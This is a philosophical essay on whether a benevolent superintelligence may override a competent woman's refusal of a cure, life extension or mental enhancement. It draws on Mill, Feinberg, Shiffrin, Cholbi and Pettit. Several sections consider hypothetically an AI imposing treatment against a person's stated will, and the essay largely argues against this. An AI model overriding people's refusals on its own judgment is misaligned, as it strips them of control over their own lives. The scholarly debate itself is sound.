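Refusals made from fear are harder to judge, because a frightened person can know all the facts. It helps to ask whether she would want to get rid of the fear. Someone with a needle phobia usually wishes she didn't have it, and would gladly accept the treatment in another form. But a woman horrified by the idea of a machine rebuilding her body may think horror is the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists the role of emotions and values in choice among the central philosophical questions about competence,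 so her horror alone can't show that she is incompetent.

### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Hospitals usually ask whether a patient is competent, meaning roughly that she can understand the relevant information, see that it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that doctors apply a stricter standard when a decision puts more at risk. A confused patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving injection but not to refuse it. They said doctors should assess how the patient reasons, not what she decides.

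Bioethicists are about evenly divided over this proposal. It matches how most people would treat a patient who refuses a bandage and one who refuses a ventilator. But the assessor has to judge how much harm a refusal would do, and will usually rely on their own view of what is good for the patient. An assessor who dislikes the patient's answer can then set a standard that she fails, and that she would never have faced if she had agreed.

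Culver and Gert's *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) gives a reason to doubt that a person could be competent to accept an offer but not to refuse it. On their account, two decisions are of the same kind if they require understanding the same information. Accepting and refusing life extension both require a person to understand what 500 more years would involve. If she can't understand that well enough to refuse, it is hard to see how she could understand it well enough to accept.

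In *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment*, the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan (2004) suggests another reason the stakes matter. The higher standard could leave more room for error when a mistake would be serious. The patient would need no more ability than anyone else, but doctors would need to be surer that she had it. Buchanan notes that people usually think of the standard as a balance between a patient's autonomy and her best interests.

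A simple model shows what this would mean for the three offers. Let *p* be the chance that her refusal is mistaken, *L* the number of years she would lose if it is, and *C* how bad it would be to set aside a genuine refusal, expressed as an equivalent number of lost years. Honoring the refusal does less expected damage when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*)

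Suppose that setting aside a genuine refusal is as bad as losing 15 years.

| What she refuses | Years lost | Highest acceptable chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The cure | 15 | 50% |
| Life extension | 485 | 3% |
| A later treatment with a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 | 4,985 | 0.3% |

Her mind is the same in every row, but the assessor has to be 50% sure of her in the first and 99.7% sure in the last. The abundant baseline makes the problem worse because *L* rises whenever the superintelligence improves its treatment. With a good enough treatment, no human assessor could be sure enough to let anyone refuse.

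A defender of the sliding scale has two replies. First, *C* may rise along with *L*, since giving a woman 500 years she doesn't want seems a much greater intrusion than giving her 15. If *C* and *L* rise in proportion, the acceptable chance of a mistake stays the same. Second, a superintelligence could examine her far more thoroughly than any doctor, and might well be 99.7% sure that she understands and means what she says.

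The second reply works only if the higher standard concerns evidence. If she needs greater *ability* when more is at stake, better evidence won't help, because perhaps no human mind can grasp five centuries well enough. Requiring greater ability becomes absurd for the enhancement, because she might not reason well enough to be competent to refuse better reasoning, and would then have to accept the procedure before she could validly turn it down.

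*Ditching Decision Making Capacity* argues that the standard idea of capacity doesn't fit the ethical reasons for letting patients decide or for taking decisions away from them. Here it would be clearer to say that the woman understands the offer as well as a person can, and then argue openly about whether so large a loss could justify overriding her refusal.

### Preferring things as they are

People tend to prefer the situation they are already in. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among the customers with unreliable service, about 58% chose to keep it and fewer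 than 6% chose the other group's service.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an *irrational* preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They propose a way of detecting it, which can be applied to the woman as follows:

1. She says that living to about 570 would be worse for her than living to about 85.
2. The superintelligence asks about a change in the opposite direction. Would it be better to die at 60 than at 85?
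3. If she says yes, she isn't defending the usual lifespan, so there is no reason to suspect this bias.
4. If she says no, she thinks that 85 is better than either a longer or a shorter life. She then has to explain why the best length for her happens to be roughly the length people already get.

The test shifts the burden of proof because many lifespans are possible, and few of them can be better than both slightly shorter and slightly longer ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution and 21st-century medicine had given us one of those few. Bostrom and Ord put this challenge to the President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but also said it wouldn't want to shorten present ones.

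Ezekiel Emanuel easily passes this test. He thinks 75 years is enough, and Americans who reach 65 can expect to live to about 85, so he prefers a shorter life than he would probably get. In Pew's 2025 survey, 16% of adults also said they wanted to live to an age below 80.

People who answer 85 can pass too, but they need a reason. Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons to keep things as they are. Evolution might already have found the best value, though it favors traits that spread genes, not necessarily traits that make people's lives go well. Changing might cost too much or be too risky, but the free offer removes most of those worries. The woman would do better to appeal to what she values about growing old. If she wants to go through each stage of life at about the same time as her friends, she has a reason not to die at 60 or live to 570.

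Bostrom and Ord add the Double Reversal Test to account for the burdens of changing. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life, so that people who would have died at 85 will die at 60. A permanent treatment slows aging just enough to cancel the effect, and the woman takes it. Years later the pollution clears, and she can now expect to live to about 110. If taking up heavy smoking to get back to 85 seems absurd to her, she apparently thinks living to 110 is good after all, and should have wanted the treatment even without the pollution.

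This is persuasive, but part of the absurdity comes from the smoking. If she could get back to a normal lifespan just by skipping her next dose, someone who values an ordinary old age wouldn't find that absurd.

The tests are also weaker for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. It is suspicious if the best lifespan is 85 and both 80 and 90 are worse, but much less so if the best is somewhere between 60 and 570, since that range covers 510 years. The woman may therefore have more trouble explaining why she refuses ten more healthy years than why she refuses 485.

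Even a preference for what she already has needn't be a mistake. In one experiment, researchers gave students a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which isn't irrational. They are mainly interested in judgments about what would be good overall, where fondness doesn't justify favoring what one already has. But the woman is deciding about her own life, and her fondness for it is surely relevant.

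### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because they can't have something else. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have worried about women in poor communities who say they are content with little food or schooling because they never expected more.

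Throughout human history, no one has been able to prevent death in old age, so we should expect people to have found ways of being content with it. The belief that 85 years is enough may have begun as a consolation and persisted in the woman's mind even though she no longer needs consoling.

But people who faced the same inevitable death reached very different conclusions about it. In a Pew Research Center survey of American religious traditions, the Quaker writer Margery Post Abbott says that Quakers believe people should accept death and not struggle to delay it. Rabbi Barry Freundel expects most Jewish scholars to support radical life extension, since Judaism sees more life as better. If necessity alone had shaped these views, they would probably be more alike. A Quaker whose acceptance of death is connected to the rest of her faith has a reason that doesn't depend on death being unavoidable.

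The offer provides a test, because Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change. A fox given a ladder should soon start to like grapes. The woman may need time, because she has had 70 years to get used to the idea of dying. If she has known for several years that she can have the treatment, has made friends with people who took it and still doesn't want it, sour grapes becomes a poor explanation. It is also less likely if she says that the extra centuries would contain wonderful things and that she prefers her own life anyway, because she isn't belittling what she turns down.

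### A life she can't imagine

Even without all these errors, the woman would not know what the other life is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say that it is marvelous, but that you can't understand it while you are human. You can't compare the two lives by imagining yourself in each, because you can't imagine being a vampire. You can't rely on your friends either, since becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

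Paul says that some experiences teach us things we couldn't learn any other way, and that some change what we care about most. Having a first child often does both. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

The cure isn't transformative, because it would return the woman to a life she knows, but the enhancement could be. Life extension is partly transformative. Her first treated year would be much like the one before it, but she has no idea what it is like to be 400. Refusing is more familiar, but not entirely, because she has never been a frail 85-year-old among friends who haven't aged.

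A valid choice doesn't require full information, since people validly decide to have children without knowing what parenthood will be like. If full information were necessary, she could not validly accept or refuse the enhancement, and the superintelligence couldn't enhance anybody with their informed consent. It seems enough that she knows what anyone can know beforehand, including that the procedure may change her values.

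Bostrom and Ord point out that children grow into very different people, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. This is a good reason not to fear every profound change. But a six-year-old has few settled commitments to lose, while a 70-year-old may have built her whole life around hers.

### What she would want if she knew more

A superintelligence might be able to work out what the woman would say if she did understand. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole. A superintelligence should, he suggested, act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agree. In one of his examples, someone who wants a diamond picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving them box B is closer to what they want than giving them box A.

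Suppose the superintelligence models a better-informed version of the woman, and this version accepts life extension. Whether that should count against her actual refusal depends on why the modeled version accepts. If the woman refused because she wrongly expected to be bedridden, and the modeled version differs only in knowing she wouldn't be, then her refusal rested on a factual mistake. But if the modeled version has thought about the question for the equivalent of 1,000 years and come to love topology, it is much less clear that its answer is hers.

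Yudkowsky calls this difference distance. A person would probably agree with a short-distance result once someone explained it to her, but she would find a long-distance result incomprehensible. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use her imagined yes against her actual no. At a short distance, the imagined yes is unnecessary, because the superintelligence can explain what it found using the model and let her answer again. If she still refuses after a good explanation, either the explanation left something out or the distance was longer than it seemed.

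Predicting that a person would agree is also not the same as having her agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon who knows that a patient would consent after ten more minutes of conversation should have that conversation before operating. Mill held that a voluntary choice is evidence of what a person finds desirable, or at least endurable, so her actual answer should carry some weight in the prediction. If a model's confident prediction contradicts her answer, the prediction may rest on a mistake about her.

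The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more limited use for imagined agreement, in which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. Since we know we can become depressed, we might all agree in advance to let others stop a suicide attempt for long enough to check whether depression caused it. By the same reasoning, the woman might agree to a few days' delay before her refusal of the cure takes effect. This would permit the superintelligence to check whether she meant her refusal, but not to treat her permanently if she did.

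The philosopher Peter Railton suggested that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, which is different from what the informed version would choose for itself. A fully informed version of a 70-year-old woman might accept 500 years of life because she understands topology and has plans for the extra centuries. The actual woman has no such plans and has said no, and her informed version might still want the superintelligence to leave her alone.

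## Does it matter whether the offer prevents a harm or adds a benefit?

Even if nobody can work out what the woman would want, there may be more reason to clear her infection than to improve a memory that already works. Seana Shiffrin, who defines harm as a conflict between people's wills and their lives, defends a similar distinction. She thinks preventing a harm can justify doing something to people without their consent, even when providing a much larger benefit wouldn't justify it.

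Her argument comes from a 1999 paper about whether children can sue over having been born. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* illustrates the problem with Jimmy, who has a painful condition that he couldn't have been born without but whose life is still worth living. Feinberg had compared the people responsible for such a birth to a rescuer who breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling her out of the water. The swimmer can't demand payment for her arm, since she is far better off alive. Shiffrin thinks the comparison fails, because the rescuer saves the swimmer from something worse, whereas creating Jimmy didn't save him from anything. Her general argument runs roughly as follows:

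1. It is permissible to break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save her from drowning.
2. It is wrong to break her arm to give her "supernormal memory", twenty extra IQ points or the ability to drink heavily without side effects, even if she gains more than she loses.
3. So preventing a greater harm can justify harming someone without her consent, but providing a greater pure benefit can't.

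A pure benefit, in Shiffrin's terms, is a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm.

### Gold from the sky

Shiffrin's best-known example involves a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who already have plenty of money. In Singh's retelling in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Wealthy can reach them only by dropping a hundred cubes of gold from his plane. He tries not to hit anyone but knows he could injure or kill somebody. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one of them, Unlucky, ends up with a broken arm. Although he also gets a cube and may be better off overall, Shiffrin thinks Wealthy owes him damages.

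In Shiffrin's view, it would make no difference if the cube were worth a billion dollars. The broken arm is a harm because it opens a gap between Unlucky's life and his will. He could close some or all of that gap by agreeing to the injury for the sake of the gold. A bigger cube gives him more reason to agree, but he still hasn't agreed. Shiffrin also doubts that Wealthy can appeal to what Unlucky would have said, because it isn't clear whether his consent would have to be likely, certain or rationally required. When someone is drowning, we presume that she consents to being rescued unless we have evidence that she doesn't. Shiffrin thinks we should presume that a person doesn't consent when the intervention would bring her a pure benefit.

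But nearly everyone would accept a broken arm for a billion dollars, so Wealthy could say that he gave Unlucky what any sensible person would have chosen. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, replies that a patient can demand compensation for a harm that came with a benefit she never asked for, even if she is glad of the benefit, but can't reasonably demand it if her rescuer had to injure her to save her. This reply is convincing when the gold is worth a few thousand dollars, but when it is worth a billion, Unlucky's complaint about his arm starts to seem petty.

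Shiffrin also mentions a weaker version of her view, on which a pure benefit can justify a harm but has to be larger than the harm that a rescuer would have to prevent. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest a way to get a similar result with a single scale. Pick a reference point, count losses below it more heavily than gains above it, and let each further unit matter less. For example, suppose a gain of size *G* counts for √*G* and a loss of size *L* counts for 2√*L*. The gain outweighs the loss when:

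√*G* > 2√*L*, or *G* > 4*L*

A benefit now has to be more than four times as large as the harm, but a valuable enough cube will always pass. This fits most people's reactions to the billion dollars better than Shiffrin's strict rule does. However, the result again depends on the choice of baseline. The 485 extra years are a gain compared with an ordinary life, but going without them is a loss compared with what the woman's neighbors have, and the formula gives losses twice the weight.

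Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, denies that harms give us stronger reasons than equally large benefits. Suppose an act would bring you 10 units of good and 9 of bad. If bad counts double, you shouldn't do it, even though it would leave you better off. Bradley thinks this can't be right. Shiffrin can agree, because she allows people to accept harms for the sake of benefits in their own lives. She objects to imposing that trade on someone else, and Bradley grants that it is natural to think we need permission to do so.

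### Silence and refusal

Shiffrin permits the rescue only if there is no evidence that the person would object. The drowning swimmer is unconscious and has left no instructions, but the 70-year-old with the infection has understood the offer and said no. Under Shiffrin's condition, the superintelligence may not override her refusal even to save her life, so anyone who thinks the size of her loss could justify force needs a different argument.

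The same goes for the billion-dollar cube. If Unlucky had sent a message the week before asking Wealthy not to throw gold at him, the gold's value would hardly excuse Wealthy. The benefit may seem large enough to excuse him in the example as given, but there Unlucky never had a chance to object.

Shiffrin's distinction matters more for people who haven't accepted or refused the offer. Suppose the superintelligence finds the woman unconscious, with no record of what she wants. By Shiffrin's reasoning, it should cure her infection but wait until she wakes up to offer memory enhancement or life extension. Shiffrin suggests that people who want to avoid being saved from harm have a greater burden to make their wishes known. So if the woman would refuse the cure, she should say so in advance, but she needn't do anything to avoid being enhanced.

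Shiffrin's argument is about *harming* people to benefit them, but the superintelligence's treatments don't break anyone's arm. If the enhancement is painless, it may seem that nobody needs to ask permission. Singh describes a tour leader on a train through a rainforest who sees a magnificent sunset while all the passengers are asleep. There isn't time to wake them one by one, so the leader wakes them all by sending a mild electric current through their seats. Singh thinks such an act could look acceptable only because the shock is trivial.

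Painless brain surgery isn't trivial in the way that waking passengers to see a sunset is. The passengers can go back to sleep, but the woman would wake up with a mind she hadn't chosen. Shiffrin adds that a transformative benefit from a known giver may need more justification because it can create hierarchy, dependence or a duty of gratitude.

Singh argues that the clearest cases of justified paternalism all prevent harm. Cigarette taxes protect people from disease, and compulsory schooling protects children from the damage a lack of education can do. But we can describe almost any benefit as preventing a harm. For example, we could say that the enhancement protects the woman from forgetting things.

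### Is aging a disease?

Doctors and insurers have long used a similar distinction between treatment, which restores or protects health, and enhancement, which goes beyond what health requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), they use it to limit what doctors must provide and insurance must cover, and to decide which research gets priority. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) argues that scarce resources make some limits unavoidable. A superintelligence with unlimited supplies doesn't need to ration, so the distinction matters here mainly for deciding what to do for people who can't be asked.

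The encyclopedia describes three ways to distinguish treatment from enhancement. One is to call an intervention a treatment if the medical profession endorses it. But the profession keeps expanding what it regards as medical, so halting aging would become a treatment as soon as doctors generally offered it as one.

Another approach defines treatment as restoring normal function, meaning what others of similar age and sex can do. The 70-year-old already functions like other 70-year-olds, so halting her aging would be an enhancement. But suppose nearly everyone else accepts the offer. By the time she is 85, most 85-year-olds will be as healthy as people of 70 or younger, and her ordinary frailty will put her below the norm. Halting her aging would then count as treatment, even though her body would be the same as if the others had refused. Vaccines are also a problem for this approach, because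 they are plainly part of medicine but can raise resistance to disease above the normal range.

Under the third approach, something is a treatment if it deals with a diagnosable disease. Faragher (2015), in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, traces the disagreement over whether aging is a disease back to the ancient world. The Hippocratic writers essentially regarded it as one, but the physician Galen thought aging was natural. According to Faragher, Galen reasoned that aging isn't a disease because disease is abnormal function, and what happens to everyone can't be abnormal.

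Faragher replies by imagining a country called Nofruit, where everyone has scurvy. By Galen's reasoning, scurvy there is a natural condition, and most scientists wouldn't look for a cure even though orange juice would work. Faragher also argues that aging and disease share many causes. For example, senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing, contribute to both wrinkles and cardiovascular disease.

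Nofruit shows that a universal condition can still be bad for people and worth treating. It doesn't show that every universal limit is a disease. Nobody can remember every page they have read, for example, and that isn't a disease. People from Nofruit could go abroad and see healthy gums, whereas nobody has yet met a human who doesn't age, though the woman will meet many once her neighbors take the treatment.

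*Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) reports that the idea of aging as a disease is gaining popularity in biomedical science. Yet many writers on the ethics of enhancement treat greatly extended life as a standard example of enhancement, and Blackford does the same, with some reservations.

Shiffrin doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she says that natural deaths, ordinary pains and common diseases can all be harms. The reasons for relieving them, she argues, are no weaker when they happen to everybody. Life extension therefore seems to prevent harm, since it prevents frailty and postpones death, while greater mental powers seem to add a benefit. But Shiffrin also says that "ordinary inabilities" can be harms, and it isn't obvious why ordinary forgetfulness shouldn't be one of them. She acknowledges that critics think she counts too much as harm.

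Her answer has to be that a harm requires a serious conflict with the person's will, and that most people's memories don't conflict with their will in this way. The enhancement then still counts as a benefit, but life extension is harder to classify for this woman. If she is content to die at about 85, her death may not conflict with her will either. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that masochists harm themselves even though they get what they want. If that is right, the woman's contentment can't by itself show that her frailty and death are harmless.

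### When everyone else has a better memory

On Shiffrin's view, the same lack can be a harm in one place but not in another. Being deaf is often a harm in a community where nearly everyone hears. It might not have been one on Martha's Vineyard in the 19th century, when both deaf and hearing people there used sign language.

A woman who refuses the enhancement has a good enough memory today for anything she wants to do. If everyone else accepts, her friends may talk too fast for her to follow and assume that she remembers a contract she read once, months ago. Shiffrin doesn't count every frustrated wish as a harm, but she thinks that widespread and persistent frustration can make someone's life foreign to them. The enhancement could then turn from a pure benefit into a way of preventing harm, just because other people had accepted it.

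Martha's Vineyard also suggests a remedy that leaves the person unchanged. Many of the islanders who could hear learned to sign. A superintelligence could likewise explain the contract to her, or encourage her friends to slow down when she is in the room. If it can remove most of her difficulties this way, it has little reason to change her brain to prevent harm. Some difficulties would remain, since her friends might enjoy conversations that nobody can slow down for her. But missing that pleasure is much closer to losing a benefit than to suffering a harm.

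What a person had before also matters. Shiffrin can explain why Unruh's brilliant professor is harmed by losing IQ points, since a duller mind is foreign to someone who has built her life around being brilliant. But Rabenberg imagines a brain injury that leaves a genius with both average intelligence and average wishes, so nothing in her new life conflicts with her will. She still seems worse off for the injury, and Shiffrin cannot easily explain why.

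Suppose the 70-year-old accepts the enhancement, and ten years later an illness threatens to undo it while she is unconscious. Shiffrin thinks it would normally be wrong to harm a patient just to preserve a pure benefit, but she allows two exceptions. The patient's earlier choice of similar surgery may show what she wants now, or the patient may identify with the benefit so strongly that losing it would be a harm. So there could be good grounds for restoring an enhanced memory to a woman who accepted one, even if there are none for giving it to a woman who has never wanted it.

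### Counting only the gain

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane give no weight to the distinction between treatment and enhancement. Hirsch explains that their welfarist account defines enhancement as any state of a person's body or mind that raises her chance of a good life in her circumstances. On this definition, most medical treatment counts as enhancement. Even dulling someone's hearing could be an enhancement if she has to live somewhere very noisy.

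Growth hormone shows the appeal of judging an intervention by how much good it does, not by whether it treats a disorder. Suppose two boys are equally short and other children bully both of them. One has a hormone disorder, and the other simply inherited his height. By the usual distinction, giving hormones to the first boy is treatment and giving them to the second is enhancement, although both have the same problem and the same drug would help. Savulescu and colleagues also argue that adding ten points to the IQs of many people who score in the 70s could do more good than adding ten points to the IQs of a few people who score 60, even if only the few have a medical condition.

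If we compare the three offers only by how much they would add, life extension is far ahead, since it adds 485 years and the cure adds 15. Refusing a painless cure at 70 would then be much less serious than wanting to die of old age at 85. Yet most people would probably find refusing the cure more alarming. The difference between preventing harm and adding benefits can't fully explain this, since both treatments postpone death. The reason may be that a woman who dies at 70 misses years that people ordinarily expect to have.

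Even on the welfarist account, justice or other people's interests may count against providing something that would improve someone's life. The account also depends heavily on what a good life is, which Hirsch complains its defenders never adequately define. This matters most for mental powers. By the welfarist definition, a better memory that greatly raised a contented gardener's test scores but made her life no better wouldn't be an enhancement.

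### Where the three offers fall

| Test | The cure | Life extension | Greater mental powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prevent a harm? | Yes, unless her refusal makes the death no harm to her | Yes for someone who dreads old age, but less clear for someone content to die at 85 | No, unless ordinary powers have become a serious handicap |
| Does it restore normal function? | Yes | No, until most people have stopped aging | No, until most people have accepted the offer |
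| Does it treat a disease? | Yes | Only if aging is a disease | No |
| How much would it add? | About 15 years | About 485 years | Unclear, and possibly nothing |

The cure falls in the same category on most of these tests, but the category for life extension depends on what the woman wants, what other people do and how doctors classify aging.

Agar classifies enhancements as moderate or radical, not by whether they prevent a harm or add a benefit. Blackford quotes Agar's definition of moderate enhancement as improvement to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. Radical enhancement goes far beyond those levels. Giving an average person twenty IQ points would be moderate, since many people already have an IQ of 120. Agar could therefore welcome that benefit, although Shiffrin wouldn't let anyone impose it. Five hundred more years of life would be radical, even if every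 dose prevented a harm. But Agar is asking which improvements are worth having, and answering that doesn't settle which ones we may give people without their consent.

Life extension is the hardest case to classify because it both relieves frailty and adds centuries of life. Gems argues that medicine can't separate treating aging from extending life, but a superintelligence might be able to. It could offer the woman sound knees, clear eyesight and a reliable heart until she is 85, while leaving her chance of dying each year roughly unchanged. If she accepts this but declines the extra centuries, she isn't refusing relief from frailty. The remaining disagreement is about whether dying at 85 would itself harm her.

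## Why do liberals leave such refusals alone?

Liberals can agree that the woman loses 485 years by refusing life extension, and even that she harms herself, and still hold that nobody may treat her against her will. John Stuart Mill's liberty principle, the classic statement of this position, allows society to interfere with an adult's conduct only to prevent harm to other people. Mill meant the principle to limit public opinion as well as law because, as Grill explains, he thought public opinion could be just as invasive. Other people may reason and plead with the woman, but if she still says no, her own good doesn't justify forcing her.

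Mill and later liberals give several arguments for this conclusion. Some get weaker when the would-be benefactor knows far more than the person refusing, but at least one gets stronger.

### Does she know best?

Mill's most practical argument is that each person knows her own interests best and cares most about promoting them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in the 1960s that Mill was too optimistic, because people overlook consequences, act on passing desires or inner compulsions, and fall for subtle manipulation.

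Mill's argument is much weaker when a superintelligence could make the choice instead. The argument supports leaving the choice to the woman only if she is more likely than anyone else to get it right. If she would choose what is best for her 80% of the time and the superintelligence would 99% of the time, the same reasoning favors letting the superintelligence choose. The superintelligence is also benevolent by assumption, so it may care about her interests more steadily than she does.

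Mill could still say that she knows her own feelings and circumstances better than any outsider. That is plausible when the outsider is a doctor she has just met. A superintelligence that has talked with her every day for years might predict better than she can whether she would enjoy living past 200. But if she refuses because she thinks a life ought to include old age, she isn't making a prediction, so better predictions won't show that she is wrong.

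Mill also argues that people develop their abilities by making their own choices. If this is a claim about training, it gives her little protection from being forced to accept the treatments. The enhancement would improve her reasoning more than one hard decision could, and 500 more years would give her far more decisions to practice on. Someone who cared only about developing her abilities might force both treatments on her.

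The argument is stronger if development and individuality are parts of well-being, not just ways of getting it, which Grill points out is Mill's view. The woman's life is then better for her partly because she has shaped it, and a perfect memory installed against her will can't replace that. This matters more for a general policy of overriding her than for a single decision. She would still run the rest of her life if the superintelligence overrode only this refusal. But if it overrode her whenever she was about to make a serious mistake, her important choices would take effect only when it agreed with them.

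Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects something like this even from an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Once a machine reliably makes better decisions, deciding for yourself starts to look illogical, and people who stop deciding lose the skill. Krook compares the result to putting the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who can't. Krook also claims that no reward could make up for losing autonomy, and likens people who give it up for comfort to slaves. That seems too strong for a single forced cure, since the woman would have a serious complaint but would still run her own life after going home the next day.

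Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that everyone could learn from the results. If everyone had to accept life extension, nobody could see how growing old turns out for someone who chose it. This is another reason to let the woman refuse, though it would be monstrous to keep her aging just so that others could learn from it.

### Sovereignty over one's own life

Feinberg defends such refusals mainly by appealing to what he calls personal sovereignty. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compares a person to an independent country, which has authority over its territory even if it governs badly. A wiser neighbor may not annex a province to run it better. Likewise, a competent adult has authority over her body and the major decisions of her life, however much her choices harm her. On this view, the woman may refuse the superintelligence's benefits even though it is much wiser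 than she is, because her authority doesn't depend on how well she chooses.

Sovereignty also rules out small, painless intrusions. Suppose the superintelligence could clear her infection with a puff of vapor while she slept. A foreign patrol that crosses a border for five minutes violates the country's sovereignty even if it hurts nobody, and by the same reasoning the vapor would violate hers.

Outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop a massacre, but that doesn't justify overriding the woman's refusal, because she is refusing only for herself and the victims of a massacre haven't chosen to die. Feinberg protects her choice only if it is voluntary enough to be hers, and some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think he gives sovereignty too much weight when the loss is very large. Neither limit depends on how much the benefactor knows.

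### Is it an insult if the other party is right?

Many liberals think paternalism is insulting because it treats an adult as a poor judge of her own life. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) says the more basic insult is that paternalists replace another person's judgment with their own because they think theirs is better on the matter at hand. They needn't think the other person is childish or incompetent, so a financial expert can be paternalistic toward someone who handles money well.

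Cholbi thinks paternalism insults people *because* it intrudes on their reasoning, breaking the usual connection between what a person concludes and what she does. If the superintelligence overrode the woman, it would break that connection even though its belief that it had better judgment would be true, at least about medicine. Cholbi also thinks we should defer to people's rational agency even when they aren't using it very well. Anyone who thinks the insulting message is the basic wrong has more trouble here, because they need to say what is insulting about a true belief, when a chess champion doesn't insult a beginner by expecting to win.

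Cholbi thinks some intrusions are worse than others. Suppose a friend wants you to be more frugal. He finds it more objectionable for her to disable the pop-up ads on your computer that feed your compulsive spending than to insist that you not buy her birthday presents. He divides rational agency into roughly three powers: recognition (seeing what is worth pursuing), discrimination (choosing among those things) and satisfaction (achieving what one has chosen). The more central a power is to a person's identity, the worse it is to interfere with it.

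On this view, treating the woman because she can't face a needle would be less serious than treating her because she has the wrong idea of a complete life. Forced enhancement would be stranger than either, because it would improve her reasoning by intruding on it about as directly as anyone could.

On Cholbi's view, even an offer can be paternalistic. His example is bribing someone to do what is good for them, which adds a reason unrelated to any they already had. Promising to name a concert hall after the woman if she accepts the treatment would be paternalistic in this way, but explaining the treatment to her would not. It can also be paternalistic to withhold information for her own good, such as the fact that a neighbor accepted and regretted it.

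Cholbi thinks paternalism can be permissible, depending on how much the person gains and how the intervention engages with her rational will. His objection therefore still applies when the benefactor knows best, but a big enough benefit might outweigh it.

### Living at another's discretion

Republican political philosophers, a school unrelated to the American party, define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit, the best-known recent defender of this view, calls such subjection "domination". The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment.

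This worry grows with the benefactor's power. A hospital that treats people by force has to answer to judges, journalists and angry relatives, but perhaps nobody could stop a superintelligence. Its benevolence doesn't remove the worry, because the master in the example is kind too.

Even if the superintelligence honors her refusal, that doesn't help much, because she would still depend on it to keep doing so. A republican would want protection that doesn't rely on its goodwill, such as people who can correct it or shut it down. A machine built so that it *cannot* override a refusal has no discretion, so it seems to be no more her master than a locked door is. But whoever built it may be able to rebuild it, and she would then depend on them.

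The same worry could be her reason for refusing. If life extension requires regular doses, accepting it means relying on one supplier for the next five centuries. She has no reason to think the supply will ever stop, but she may dislike that somebody could stop it. This reason is intelligible, but few people would find it strong enough, since most already depend on distant farms and power stations and hardly anyone would rather die than rely on them.

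### Can she wrong herself?

Even if nobody may interfere, the woman might be doing something wrong. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that she can't be wronging *herself*, because the idea of a duty to oneself is incoherent. His argument, as Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, presents it, has three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
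3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Suppose the woman owed it to herself to accept the treatment. By the first two premises, she would have a right against herself and could release herself from the duty by giving up that right. But by the third premise, she can't release herself, so she has no such duty.

The woman can still have duties to other people about what she does with her own body. Someone who promises a friend not to smoke this week owes it to the friend not to smoke, even in private. If she had promised her husband to take the treatment, refusing it could wrong him.

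Muñoz rejects the third premise. He argues that we have the same rights against ourselves that other people have against us, but that we normally waive them just by choosing to do what they forbid. He thinks such a right still has a use, even though it is so easy to waive, because it can justify refusing to make a sacrifice. Suppose a stranger needs your spare kidney more than you do. Giving it away would be admirable, and your right doesn't make that wrong. But you may keep the kidney because it is yours, and your right justifies refusing anyone who says you must give it away.

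If someone told the woman that she must accept life extension because that would do the most good, she could likewise answer that it is her body. If she accepted after all, she wouldn't be violating any right.

Muñoz thinks we can still wrong ourselves if we do something to ourselves that would wrong another person even with their consent, such as causing egregious harm. To apply this test to the refusals, we can ask whether leaving a competent adult untreated at her own considered request would wrong her. It is hard to see how it would in the case of life extension. Doctors honor such requests in the case of the cure, though some people would be horrified by a friend who stood by. Calling the loss of 485 years an egregious harm would change the answer for life extension, but it would also suggest that anyone who respects her refusal wrongs her.

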